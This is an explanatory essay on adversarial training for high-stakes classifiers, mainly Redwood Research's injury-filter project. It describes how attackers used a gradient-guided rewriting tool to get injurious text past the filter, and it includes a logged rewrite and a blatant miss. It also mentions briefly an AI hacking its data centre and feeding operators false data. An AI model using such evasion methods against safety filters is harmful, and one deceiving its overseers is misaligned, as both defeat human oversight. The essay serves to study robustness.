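# Can adversarial training eliminate failures in high-stakes classifiers?

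## What adversarial training is and what it would mean for the defender to win

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail. Companies that run language models use them as filters. One classifier checks what a user asks, another may check the model's answer before it is sent, and the system blocks anything classified as forbidden. Most filtering mistakes do little harm. A spam message that gets through, for example, wastes a few seconds of the reader's time. A classifier is high-stakes if wrongly allowing even one input could do serious harm, as with a filter that must stop a language model from giving out instructions for a weapon. Adversarial training is a common way to make such classifiers harder to fool. Developers search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, add them to its training data, retrain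 it and search again. It is unclear whether enough rounds of this can remove the failures or only make the remaining ones harder to find.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier of this kind usually produces a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the filter blocks. Two sorts of mistake follow. A miss, or false negative, is a forbidden item that gets through, and a false positive is a harmless item that the filter blocks. Lowering the threshold trades the one for the other. Suppose that 10,000 messages arrive, 100 of them forbidden and 9,900 harmless. An invented but realistic filter might behave like this:

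| Threshold | Misses (of 100 forbidden) | False positives (of 9,900 harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 990 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2,475 |
| 0 | 0 | 9,900 |

At a threshold of 0.01, the filter blocks 25 harmless messages for every forbidden one, and one forbidden message still gets through. The classifier is confidently wrong about that message, scoring it below 0.01, so the operator can catch it only by blocking nearly everything. Someone trying to fool the filter is looking for messages like this.

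How low an operator can set a classifier's threshold depends on how much harm a false positive does. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested an injury filter on a story-writing task at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The filter could reject about a quarter of the harmless sentences with hardly any loss, because the story generator wrote replacements. But when a chatbot refuses a chemistry student's homework question, the student is left without an answer.

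### Why ordinary training leaves rare failures in place

The defender wins if the system does its intended job well on average and never fails catastrophically in deployment, a goal Ziegler and colleagues call high-stakes reliability. The first condition is needed because a filter that blocks everything would meet the second. *Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) had already set out much the same problem, defining a catastrophe as an event so bad that we would not accept it even once. Both accounts assume a judge, perhaps a team of people, who can recognise a catastrophe on inspection but is too slow or too expensive to consult during deployment. Human labellers might closely examine tens of thousands of outputs but not hundreds of millions, and at that larger volume a filter that misses one item in a million would miss hundreds.

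Ordinary training does little about failures this rare. It adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers inside the network, to reduce its errors on a sample of examples. A failure that does not appear in the sample has no influence on the weights. It may be missing because it is improbable, or because the deployed system receives kinds of input that the sample did not contain, including inputs that someone designed to make it fail.

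Ordinary testing can also miss rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a tester needs at least 1/ε random trials to be reasonably confident that a system fails less often than some rate ε. In their example, a carmaker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles before knowing whether to sell it. Even that minimum is optimistic, because a system that fails at exactly the rate ε has about a 37% chance of getting through 1/ε trials without a failure. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three times as many trials.

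When it works, deliberate search finds failures far faster than random testing. Uesato and colleagues tested simulated agents, one driving a car and one keeping a humanoid body upright. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 random episodes. To find its falls sooner, they trained a second network to predict failure, using records from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell much more often. They then drew many starting positions and ran the agent only from the one the network rated most likely to lead to a fall. The median search found a fall after 33 episodes. For the driving agent, the median dropped from 1,000 episodes to 5. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the earlier versions failing in ways that resemble the finished agent's failures, so a failure unlike any in the earlier records would be as hard to find as before.

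### The training loop

Given unlimited access to the judge, catastrophes have a solution on paper. Run the system on every possible input, add each catastrophe to the training data with a penalty, and repeat until none is left. Christiano notes that this process must end if the learner is competent. Nobody could carry it out, though. A message of 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^940 forms. Adversarial training replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary that looks where failures seem likely:

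1. Developers train a classifier on ordinary labelled examples.
2. An adversary looks for inputs that this particular classifier gets wrong. The adversary can be a hired person, an optimisation algorithm or another language model.
3. A reliable judge confirms that each find really is a mistake. An adversary can also turn up borderline items, on which the classifier may have been right.
4. The developers mix the confirmed examples with ordinary ones and retrain.
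5. The adversary starts again on the retrained classifier, whose remaining weaknesses may lie elsewhere.

The details of adversarial training vary. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran one version on text classifiers in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a growing pool, then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn partly from the pool and partly from clean data. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved.

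It is hard to know when to stop adversarial training. In Christiano's version, the system is deployed once the adversary has found no failures in some fixed number of consecutive attempts. But an adversary can find nothing either because no failures are left or because it is not good enough at finding them, and an observer can't tell which. Christiano thought that the method had serious problems and would not work alone, though he hoped that other techniques could make up for its shortcomings.

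### The objective as a formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what the loop is trying to achieve, with image classifiers in mind:

$$\min_{w}\;\; \underset{(x,\,y)\text{ from }\mathcal{D}}{\text{average}}\;\; \max_{d\text{ in }\mathcal{S}}\;\; L(w,\; x+d,\; y)$$

- $w$ stands for the classifier's weights, which the defender chooses.
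- $x$ is an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and $y$ is its correct label.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs, and the average runs over examples drawn from it.
- $d$ is the change that the attacker makes to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets further from the correct label.

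In the formula, the attacker picks the permitted change to each input that raises the loss most (the inner max). The defender picks the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss (the outer min). Attacking a classifier means working on the inner problem, while adversarial training alternates between the two.

If the defender could drive the whole expression to nearly zero, no permitted attack would succeed, except perhaps on a vanishing share of inputs. This guarantee would cover even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it depends on finding the true maximum, which nobody can compute directly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by starting from a random permitted change and repeatedly moving every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, bringing the result back inside $\mathcal{S}$ whenever it left. For a handful of images they did this from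 100,000 random starting points and kept reaching very similar losses, which suggests that the search missed little. They added that a few isolated points with much higher loss could still exist, which hardly matters for most purposes but is the central problem for a high-stakes classifier.

The average in the formula causes a related difficulty. A very low average loss is compatible with a terrible loss on a few rare inputs. What a high-stakes filter needs is closer to

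$$\min_{w}\;\; \max_{x\text{ in }\mathcal{F}}\;\; L(w,\; x,\; \text{forbidden}),$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ contains every forbidden input that anyone could write, with a side condition that keeps false positives tolerable. The attacker no longer starts from an ordinary example and alters it a little. Any member of $\mathcal{F}$ will do.

### Small changes and unrestricted inputs

The choice of $\mathcal{S}$ or $\mathcal{F}$ is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. Much of the research on images lets the attacker change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. This bound is practical because a picture of a cat with imperceptible changes is still a picture of a cat, so a computer can produce millions of labelled attacks without a person having to label each one.

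Real attackers seldom have to keep within such bounds. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) ranks attackers from most to least constrained. The most constrained attacker is given an input and can change it only in ways that no human could notice. The next can change it freely as long as its content survives. A third can submit anything that carries a required payload, and the last can submit anything at all. The paper's example of surviving content is a pirated stream of a boxing match. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want to see the fight and do not care whether the image is pristine. Someone trying to get forbidden instructions out of a language model is less constrained than the pirate, because any wording will do if the answer contains the instructions. An input that gets a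 model to do what its safeguards forbid is called a jailbreak, and it need not resemble any innocent message.

Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. For example, a classifier that resists small changes to every pixel can still fail when somebody rotates the image slightly (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). Their paper, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with no bound on the attacks. Defenders would submit a program that labels pictures as "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains, and attackers could submit any picture. One confident error on a picture that every human judge found obvious would break the defence. To rule out a program that always abstains, each entry had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. Without a bound, people must judge every attack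 by eye. They must also judge attacks on text filters when no program can check whether a text belongs to the forbidden category.

### Elimination, price and growth

A defence that lasted the 90 days would be impressive. It would show that finding a confident error takes more skill and effort than the prize attracted in that time, but it would not prove that the program makes none. People who ask whether the defender wins may be asking any of three questions.

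Three questions bear on whether the defender has won. The first is whether any input can still get a forbidden item through. The second is how much time, money or computing power it takes to find such an input. The third is whether the attacker's or the defender's required effort grows faster as both invest more. A defender can do badly on the first question and well on the second, as makers of bank vaults do. Ziegler and colleagues accept that current techniques may be unable to prevent every catastrophic failure and that very low failure rates are hard to measure. They therefore propose measuring the failure rate on inputs designed to cause failure, and the difficulty of finding a new failure. The difficulty measure addresses the second question. Neither measure can prove that no failures remain, although easily finding a new one proves that some do.

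An attack can become more expensive while the defender still loses ground, because the defender's spending may grow faster than the attacker's. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, which is about armies and cyberattacks, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) divide the defender's spending by the least an attacker must spend to reach a chosen level of success. A larger ratio favors the attacker. Suppose a company spends $1 million on its filter and an attacker needs $10,000 to beat it, a ratio of 100. If the company doubles its spending to $2 million and the attacker then needs $15,000, the attack costs 50% more, but the ratio rises to about 133, so the defender is losing ground by this measure. If the attacker instead needed $30,000, the ratio would fall to about 67. Howe and colleagues later applied the same kind of test to text classifiers, using computing power instead of dollars.

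The ratio need not always move in the same direction. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that extra spending by both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because the attacker can walk around it, so extending it along the whole border far more than doubles its value. The attacker benefits from gaps until the defender has covered everything. But a border has a fixed length, and it is not obvious that a defender can cover the space of possible messages in the same way.

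### What each side has going for it

A defender has to cover every opening because an attacker needs only one. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer security researcher Ross Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. A lone attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug in that time. A government defender with 10 million hours finds 100,000 by Anderson's count, and so has only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (His inputs give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which is worse for the defender.) The defender's ten-thousandfold advantage in effort is not enough, because the two sides mostly find different bugs.

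Anderson also lists ways out. A single repair, such as a better compiler, might remove a large family of bugs at once, or designers might make the critical part of the system small enough to check completely. For classifiers, much depends on whether a single repair can remove many failures. If retraining on one adversarial example fixes only that example and its near neighbours, the defender is in the position of Anderson's government tester. But if it teaches the classifier something general about the forbidden category, each round removes failures across a whole region of inputs, and the defender might eventually eliminate them all.

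The attacker also moves second. The developer has to release a classifier, and the attacker can then study it and build an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Gilmer and colleagues explain that this order matters because the defender can train on the examples of an attacker who has to commit first, whereas an attacker who responds to the finished model provides no fixed set of examples to train on.

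However, a company that runs its model on its own servers has some advantages. It can keep the weights secret, so that attackers can only send inputs and observe the outputs. It can also limit how many inputs they send and close the accounts of people who seem to be probing. Suppose each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of getting through, independently of the others. A thousand attempts then have about a 63% chance of at least one success, but a user whose account is closed after ten attempts has only about a 1% chance. An attacker with a hundred accounts is back to 63%, so the ban makes attacks harder without eliminating failures. Brown and colleagues denied their defenders these protections and gave attackers the full code and weights, because they wanted to know whether errors existed, not just whether they were hard to find. A company that publishes its weights gives up the same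 protections.

The defender can also retrain on attacks it has seen, which gives it some of the advantage of moving second. How much this helps depends on when the company notices an attack. If an attack takes hundreds of failed attempts to develop, the company may notice those attempts before one works. If it notices only after an attack succeeds, retraining can stop the next person who tries it, but the first attacker already has the forbidden answer.

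## Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2022 Redwood Research reported an attempt to make adversarial training work without any bound on the attacks. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied many of the workers, described the target as something like 99.999% reliability, at a time when 95% or 99% was normal. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, posts online as dmz. In September 2022, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, wrote that the team had wanted a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell. The team fell well short of that, though it is less clear whether the method or the way the team carried it out was at fault.

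### A story in which nobody gets hurt

The system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth without introducing an injury. A language model, the generator, proposed a sentence. The classifier then read all four sentences and scored how likely the new one was to involve an injury. If the score was above the threshold, the generator proposed another sentence, up to 100 times.

Ziegler and colleagues used fictional injuries, which harm nobody, as a stand-in for catastrophes because people can recognise them without special training and a fairly small model could do the task acceptably well. The task also kept a difficulty that many research tasks avoid, since no program could check whether a sentence really contained an injury.

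The researchers built the generator from GPT-Neo, a freely available language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and trained it further on fan fiction. They ended up using only the beginning of an archive sorted by file name, so an unusual number of the training stories were about the teenage spy Alex Rider. They built the classifier from DeBERTa, a model designed to analyse text rather than write it. It had 304 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the generator.

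A good deal depended on what counted as an injury. The instructions covered any new injury to a living person or animal that was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. They also covered any sentence revealing that a known injury was worse than the reader would have expected. Illness and death counted. Even so, there was room for argument. Surge AI recalled a fervent debate among its staff about whether a zombie is a living person. (For Redwood's purposes, it wasn't.)

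More than 100 people labelled snippets, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Each labeller first had to agree with Redwood's staff on ten test snippets. Labellers then answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" when asked whether a snippet's last sentence included an injury. During training, the team treated "Unsure" as "Yes" to make the classifier cautious.

The first training set had 166,210 snippets. Only 2.4% of a random sample of fan fiction snippets contained injuries, so the researchers wrote rules to pick out likely ones. One rule looked for passages with the word "sliced", a weapon and no food. These rules raised the share of injurious snippets to 10%, and the team repeated those snippets up to five times to give them more weight in training. The baseline classifier was trained on this set alone.

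### Three rounds of attack

The team then attacked its classifiers in three ways, retraining after each.

| Round | How the attackers worked | Snippets added | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People wrote snippets by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | GPT-3 paraphrased earlier examples | 12,514 | 21% |
| 3 | People rewrote snippets with a software tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first round, contractors typed a snippet into a web page that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit the snippet once its score fell below 0.05, provided they believed it still described an injury. Because they saw the exact score and not just "allowed" or "blocked", they could tell whether each change lowered it. Surge AI found that the best attackers had a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning and the patience to keep trying.

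Because human attackers are expensive, the team used GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI, in the second round to rewrite the contractors' examples with new names and details. The team kept sampling until each example had five to ten versions that the classifier accepted, and people then labelled the results. This produced data quickly, because labelling a snippet takes far less time than inventing one. But only about a fifth of the paraphrases were injurious. Many of the others had lost the injury in the rewriting or had started from a snippet without one, so the classifier was right to accept them.

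In the third round, contractors started with a snippet that contained an injury and had to rewrite it so that the injury remained but the classifier missed it. Their web page highlighted the words that most affected the score. The software found these words by calculating the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if the model's internal representation of a word changed slightly. When a contractor clicked on a word, the page listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. The software did most of the searching, but the contractor had to check that the snippet still described an injury, because no program could do that reliably.

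Ziegler and colleagues published a log of one such rewrite, which targeted the classifier from the first round. The starting text, in which a man searches rubble for survivors among a hundred bodies, scored 0.67 at 3:27 p.m. Replacing some words in the opening sentences lowered the score to 0.27, and many more replacements lowered it to 0.066. The attacker then added a clause by hand, and the score rose to 0.11. Further replacements lowered it to 0.0059, another edit by hand raised it to 0.072, and by 3:50 it was 0.002. The final text still included the bodies, but the prose had become very odd, with the speaker now hoping to "perchance encounter That Lone Wanderer".

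The team also tried to automate the search for failures. Since no program could determine which snippets contained an injury, they trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for writing snippets on which the two disagreed. Each disagreement meant that one classifier was wrong, but the mistake was often a false positive, and the language model kept producing similar snippets. Ziegler and colleagues also saw a more basic obstacle. If a language model could recognize injuries better than their best classifier, they could presumably extract that ability and use it as the classifier.

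After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything gathered so far. To keep the training set the same size, the team removed one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one it added, so any improvement had to come from the snippets' content. By the end, 18,910 of the 166,210 snippets, or about 11%, came from the attacks.

### How much harder the classifier became to fool

For the final comparison, the team used thresholds between 0.0017 and 0.0021, far stricter than the 0.05 that contractors had to beat during training. These were the lowest thresholds at which human raters still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. Over 14 days, contractors used the rewriting tool to attack the baseline classifier and the one from each round, four in all. Each day, the team randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without revealing which one, and other contractors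 checked the submissions. A smaller experiment measured how long attacks took without the tool.

| Classifier under attack | Average time per success without the tool | Average time per success with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how much chance might have affected the averages. With the tool, the time per success doubled, and the two intervals are so far apart that chance is very unlikely to explain the increase. Without the tool, the time rose by a factor of 2.2, but the true factor could plausibly be as low as 1.5 or as high as 3.5. Redwood estimated that a success against the baseline cost about $8 in wages. At the same rate of pay, a success against the final classifier would cost about $16.

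The team also tested each set of rewrites on the classifiers it was not written for. The final classifier caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier ones. These rewrites were not in the training set, so retraining had fixed more than the particular examples it used. Attacks written for the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so most of the remaining failures had probably been there from the start. If retraining had introduced them, the earlier classifiers should have caught many of these attacks.

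The remaining misses seemed milder too. One researcher rated ten snippets per classifier from 1 to 10 for how severe and how certain the injury was, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The ratings tended to fall as adversarial training went on. In the worst of the ten that fooled the baseline, somebody stares at a character's hand and exclaims, "It's your only one!" In the worst of the ten that fooled the final classifier, a woman meets her father in the afterlife, which implies only that he had died at some point. But these ratings are one person's opinion of 40 snippets, and they would also fall if violent misses remained just as common but contractors weren't looking for them.

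Many of the successes in the table were barely injuries. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial test snippets, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, they also had no "Unsure" option for the test snippets, so they labelled many borderline cases "Yes". This makes the doubling hard to interpret. If the successes against the final classifier were more doubtful than those against the baseline, the time needed to find a clear miss may have more than doubled. But the 26 minutes would then be the time needed to find a doubtful injury, which is not the sort of failure the project was meant to prevent.

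All these gains were on text designed to fool a classifier. Adversarial training did not measurably change the random failure rate, which was already very low because of the strict threshold.

### Offence and defence

When Redwood announced its results, one reader asked whether the project had worked. The reader agreed that a doubling was substantial and that several doublings might eventually make a system safe, but suspected that the first was much easier to achieve than later ones would be. The reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that nobody could find failures without tools.

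Ziegler agreed that much work remained. He thought the classifier was still quite robust by the standards of machine learning, and he guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure. But he also thought the team had made more progress in attacking the classifier than in defending it, because the rewriting tool seemed to make attacks about ten times faster. This did not worry him much, because the 4,900 or so tool-assisted snippets were few for a model with 304 million parameters, and he expected larger models to learn much more from each example. Larger models are also more expensive to build, so their developers could spend more on adversarial training without adding much to the total cost.

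The tenfold speed-up was an impression, and the team later measured a much smaller gain for ordinary contractors. The tool cut the average time per attack from 20 minutes to 13 against the baseline classifier and from 44 to 26 against the final one, making attacks 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. In a later comment, dmz called this a doubling for the weak examples that contractors were finding, and said the researchers themselves seemed to gain much more from the tool when looking for blatant failures. On the measured examples alone, defence had gained slightly more than offence, since a contractor with the tool took longer to beat the final classifier (26 minutes) than one without it took to beat the baseline (20 minutes).

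Defence looks worse if the defender's time is counted too. The third round produced about 3,000 injurious rewrites. At 13 minutes each, they would have taken around 660 hours, though probably less in practice because contractors had a looser threshold to beat during training. Together with the two earlier rounds, this work added 13 minutes to the average attack. That might be worthwhile for a company that faces thousands of casual attackers, some of whom will give up, but it isn't for a company that can't tolerate a single miss, because somebody prepared to spend 13 minutes on getting weapons instructions will probably spend 26.

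### The reassessment

By August 2022, Ziegler was less enthusiastic about the project. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, he told the podcast host Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". He said the team had made some progress against the attacks it had trained on, but probably little against some others. In the September post, dmz said that the original announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had achieved. He also reported two new findings.

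One was that the classifier had never really learned its adversarial examples. The team had held some of the third-round rewrites out of training and now scored them with the classifier. At a threshold of 0.5, it would have passed more than 99% of them as harmless. People had labelled most rewrites of this kind injurious (62% according to the paper and 79% according to the post). The post's figure may be higher because it includes rewrites labelled "Unsure".

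This seems to conflict with Ziegler and colleagues' report that each classifier missed very few of the held-back examples from the kinds of attack it had trained on. The threshold explains the difference. In use it was close to 0.002, not 0.5, so a snippet with a score of 0.01 would count as an injury at the threshold in use but as harmless at 0.5. Retraining had apparently not led the classifier to rate these snippets as likely injuries. At best it had raised their scores slightly, which was enough to block them at such a low threshold. Some of the rewrites may have scored above 0.002 even before retraining, since the contractors who wrote them only had to get the score below 0.05.

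The other finding was that the classifier missed a plainly violent injury. Using the tool, team member Nate Thomas spent about 40 minutes constructing a snippet in which two people peacefully enjoy a garden. The added sentence begins, "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", and trails off into nonsense about patrol vehicles and secret movements. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below all of the strict thresholds. Such scores are not true probabilities, and the team had warned in its first description of the work, *Redwood Research's current project*, that an early version of the classifier was extremely uncalibrated.

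Ziegler and colleagues describe a very similar snippet in the paper, one that a researcher found after about an hour, in which the man's heart explodes. The blogger Scott Alexander printed another version in Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, with a brick as the cause of death. All three use the same garden scene, so they are probably variants of one weakness. That is still a problem for a high-stakes filter, because someone who has spent an hour finding such a weakness may be able to reuse it in minutes with a different injury.

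Redwood did not publish how long the same researcher would have needed to find an equally violent miss against the baseline, so it is unclear from the 40 minutes whether adversarial training made blatant failures harder to find. After the training, they were still not very hard to find for a skilled person with a good tool.

### Borderline examples and familiar tricks

dmz did not conclude that adversarial training doesn't work. He argued that the team had made too many questionable choices for the result to count as a proper negative, and he went through the ones that he thought had mattered.

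Redwood asked contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do this was to make the injury less explicit. In a typical submission, one character tells another that she made something "look so damned easy yesterday", which hints that somebody's throat was slit the day before. A classifier trained on hints like this is unlikely to get much better at recognising exploding eyes. dmz did not blame the contractors, who had done what the team asked. He thought the team should have rewarded them for finding the most blatant failures instead.

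This is a sensible suggestion, but the team had not tested it when he made it. If each blatant miss takes 40 minutes to find, finding 3,000 would take 2,000 hours of work by people as skilled as Thomas. The researchers had used different tactics from the contractors, which Ziegler and colleagues thought partly explained why the researchers found worse failures. Better tools might reduce the work. Far fewer than 3,000 examples might also be enough, if each one taught the classifier about a broad type of injury. The experiment provides no evidence either way, because the team did not train on blatant failures.

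dmz also thought that the team had retrained too seldom. It updated the classifier only once while contractors were collecting tool-assisted rewrites. Ziegler told Filan that contractors relied on a handful of strategies, and a strategy that works will keep working until the classifier changes. Had the team retrained after every small batch, contractors would have had to keep inventing new ones. The tests on rewrites aimed at other classifiers lend this some support, since they show that retraining did protect the classifier against tactics that had worked before.

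We can't tell from these results how many attack tactics exist. Ten more doublings would raise the time per attack from 26 minutes to about 440 hours. But nobody knows how many rounds of adversarial training even a second doubling would take, and the first may well have been the easiest.

### Learning the style of the attacks

dmz suspected that much of the measured improvement was not greater robustness at all. The classifier may have learned to recognise the attacks instead of the injuries. The rewrites had a peculiar style, like the passage about the Lone Wanderer, and 62% of them were injurious, compared with 10% of the ordinary training snippets. A classifier can therefore reduce its training errors by treating peculiar prose as suspicious, without getting any better at working out who has been hurt. It would then do well against contractors using the same tool and no better against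 an attacker who wrote differently.

This would explain why the classifier gave the rewrites scores above 0.002 but rarely above 0.5, as if it had detected something suspicious without identifying what. It would also explain why performance on ordinary stories did not improve.

Contractors working without the tool also needed about twice as long to beat the final classifier, although their writing should have carried fewer of the tool's marks. This is some evidence against the idea that the classifier had learned to recognize those marks. But contractors had also written 1,492 of the training snippets by hand, so the classifier could have learned their habits too. Thomas's snippet is further evidence against the idea, because the classifier passed it despite its gibberish ending. Whatever sensitivity to odd prose the classifier had learned was therefore easy to get around.

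According to dmz, more rounds might solve this problem. Once the classifier blocks everything that looks like an attack, only attacks that look like ordinary writing get through. The classifier can't learn to catch those from their style, so training on them should force it to learn about the injuries themselves. This is a good argument, but it depends on attackers being able to keep finding failures after the easy ones are gone.

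### A small model that did not understand

dmz attributed the failure to learn the adversarial examples to the size of the model, which he thought was not smart enough to learn much from about 6,000 of them. The team had tried showing the classifier its adversarial examples three to five times as often, and this made almost no difference. It did not test this rigorously, but the result suggests that the examples' small share of the training data was not the main trouble.

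A reader named Quintin Pope tried Thomas's snippet on GPT-3. GPT-3 also got it wrong when he asked only whether the text contained violence or injury, but it found the exploding eyes when he had it go through the text one step at a time. Thomas replied that it was unsurprising for a different model to get this right, since the snippet came from an attack on Redwood's classifier. He said the relevant test was how easily someone could find a failure in the new model using the same tools. Pope answered that the snippet had fooled GPT-3 too until it reasoned step by step, so the improvement came from the reasoning and not just the change of model.

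Thomas was right that the test that matters is an attack designed for the new model, because one failed attempt with somebody else's snippet is little evidence of how such an attack would go. Pope agreed that it would be interesting to see how hard his version was to attack, but pointed out that the rewriting tool might not work on it, because the tool traces a score back to individual words and a "yes" or "no" at the end of written reasoning provides no such score. Another commenter, Sam Marks, suggested training a classifier to read the reasoning along with the snippet, which would provide a score that attackers could again use.

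Ziegler and colleagues predicted that a larger model would do substantially better but leave them in "qualitatively the same situation", because even the best models failed to understand many things that people understand. Language models have improved enormously since then, so this reason is somewhat weaker now, though an attacker still needs to find only one sentence that the model misunderstands.

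dmz thought the injury classifier project studied the wrong kind of failure. The classifier could fail by accident, because even a model that was "trying its best" might not realise that a scene involved an injury. Redwood was more worried about a capable AI system that causes a catastrophe on purpose, for example by hacking into the data centre that runs it and showing its operators false data. Only a skilled system could do this, and such a system could also easily refrain. dmz would have preferred a task with the same property. The team could have counted only vividly described injuries, and trained the generator not to write them instead of training a classifier to catch them. A weak model would then almost never fail, because describing an injury vividly takes some skill.

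This is a fair reason for Redwood to have wanted a different task, but it does not excuse a filter's failures. If a filter passes weapons instructions because it did not recognise them, the user still gets them, and attackers will look for whatever the filter does not recognise. Another of Ziegler's second thoughts applies more directly to filters. He told Filan that the team should have defined the real catastrophes narrowly and then trained the classifier to block a wider set of cases around them. Most borderline misses would then be harmless cases from the wider set, though the classifier would also produce more false positives.

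### Whether the diagnosis excuses the method

The diagnosis partly excuses adversarial training, because a classifier that never learned its adversarial examples can't show what happens when one does. One critic called the project's failure wholly unsurprising after almost a decade of unsuccessful defences against adversarial examples, but most of those defences were for images, and the critic conceded that earlier work on text was a better comparison. Nathan Helm-Burger, another reader, thought that dmz had become too hard on the project, because it was unfinished rather than failed. dmz concluded that nobody should expect to achieve robustness "easily" in a difficult setting while making lots of mistakes. He thought that the results were little evidence of what better execution could achieve on a more manageable task.

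However, the flaws used to excuse the experiment's failures also make its successes less convincing. If the classifier had learned to flag a particular style, then attacks took twice as long partly because contractors depended on that style.

The experiment also exposed a weakness that better execution might not fix. Before Thomas found his snippet, the team's measurements looked quite good. Attacks took twice as long, the misses were milder, and later classifiers resisted the attacks on earlier ones. All of these figures came from the same group of contractors, who used the same tool and similar instructions in training and testing, so the figures could not reveal failures that this group was not inclined to look for. Ziegler and colleagues partly anticipated this, warning in the paper that the results depended heavily on who was attacking and calling for more diverse attacks. A developer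 who follows that advice will find more failures, but will still depend on the attackers to think of every kind of failure.

### Repeating the experiment with stronger models

Redwood turned next to simpler tasks rather than a larger model. Rubi Hudson, a reader of the September post, asked why the team was stopping when it had so many ideas about what had gone wrong. dmz replied that the team could learn faster on simpler tasks, and that the changes he had in mind would basically have meant starting from scratch anyway. The team chose tasks on which a program could recognise a failure, so it no longer had to wait for contractors. It hoped to find out whether training on weak attacks protects a model against strong ones, how often the model needs updating, and whether training on the worst failures is necessary.

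The idea of repeating the work with a stronger model dates back to the original announcement. One reader proposed building the classifier from GPT-3 and training it only on the initial story data, to see whether a larger model would catch adversarial examples without training on any. Ziegler guessed that it would do quite a bit better and said the team was definitely interested in trying it. Another reader, sid, later asked whether there were plans to repeat the work with the larger models by then available. As of November 2025, nobody had answered.

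Howe and colleagues have since measured how adversarial training affects text classifiers of different sizes, but they used other tasks and automated attacks. A direct repeat of Redwood's experiment would need people who can write anything and have a reason to look for the most blatant injury the classifier will miss. It would also need to record how long the same people take to fool a classifier without adversarial training, which is the comparison missing from the 40-minute result.

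## What the injury classifier's reported failure rate shows

In the abstract of an early version of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that filtering cut the share of completions with an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%, roughly an 800-fold fall. The filter was the baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, though a reader skimming a paper about adversarial training could easily miss this. In the NeurIPS 2022 version, they left the figure out of the abstract and gave the doubled attack times instead.

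### Where 2.4%, 0.003% and 0.002% come from

To measure ordinary performance, the team collected 100,033 new snippets without favouring violent ones. Labellers found injuries in 2,447 of them, which is the 2.4% rate with no filter. At its strict threshold, the baseline classifier let through two of the 2,447. The failure rate depends on what one divides those two misses by.

| Two misses divided by | Result | What it measures |
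|---|---|---|
| 2,447 injurious snippets | 0.08% | Share of injuries that the filter misses |
| 100,033 snippets in the test | 0.0020% | Share of all snippets that are missed injuries |
| About 72,700 snippets that the filter accepts | 0.0028% | Share of accepted snippets that contain an injury |

The last row is close to what a reader of the stories would care about, and it rounds to 0.003%. But Ziegler and colleagues didn't get their figure by plain division. Suppose the classifier accepts only one in 50 continuations of a sword fight. The test set has one continuation per opening, so the sword fight will rarely turn up among the accepted snippets. In use, the system keeps trying until a sentence passes, so the sword fight counts as much as any other scene. The team corrected for this by giving each accepted snippet a weight:

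$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{sum of } 1/a(x) \text{ over the misses}}{\text{sum of } 1/a(x) \text{ over all accepted snippets}}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the share of continuations of the opening $x$ that the classifier accepts. The team estimated this share from 100 fresh continuations. A miss in the sword fight would have a weight of 50.

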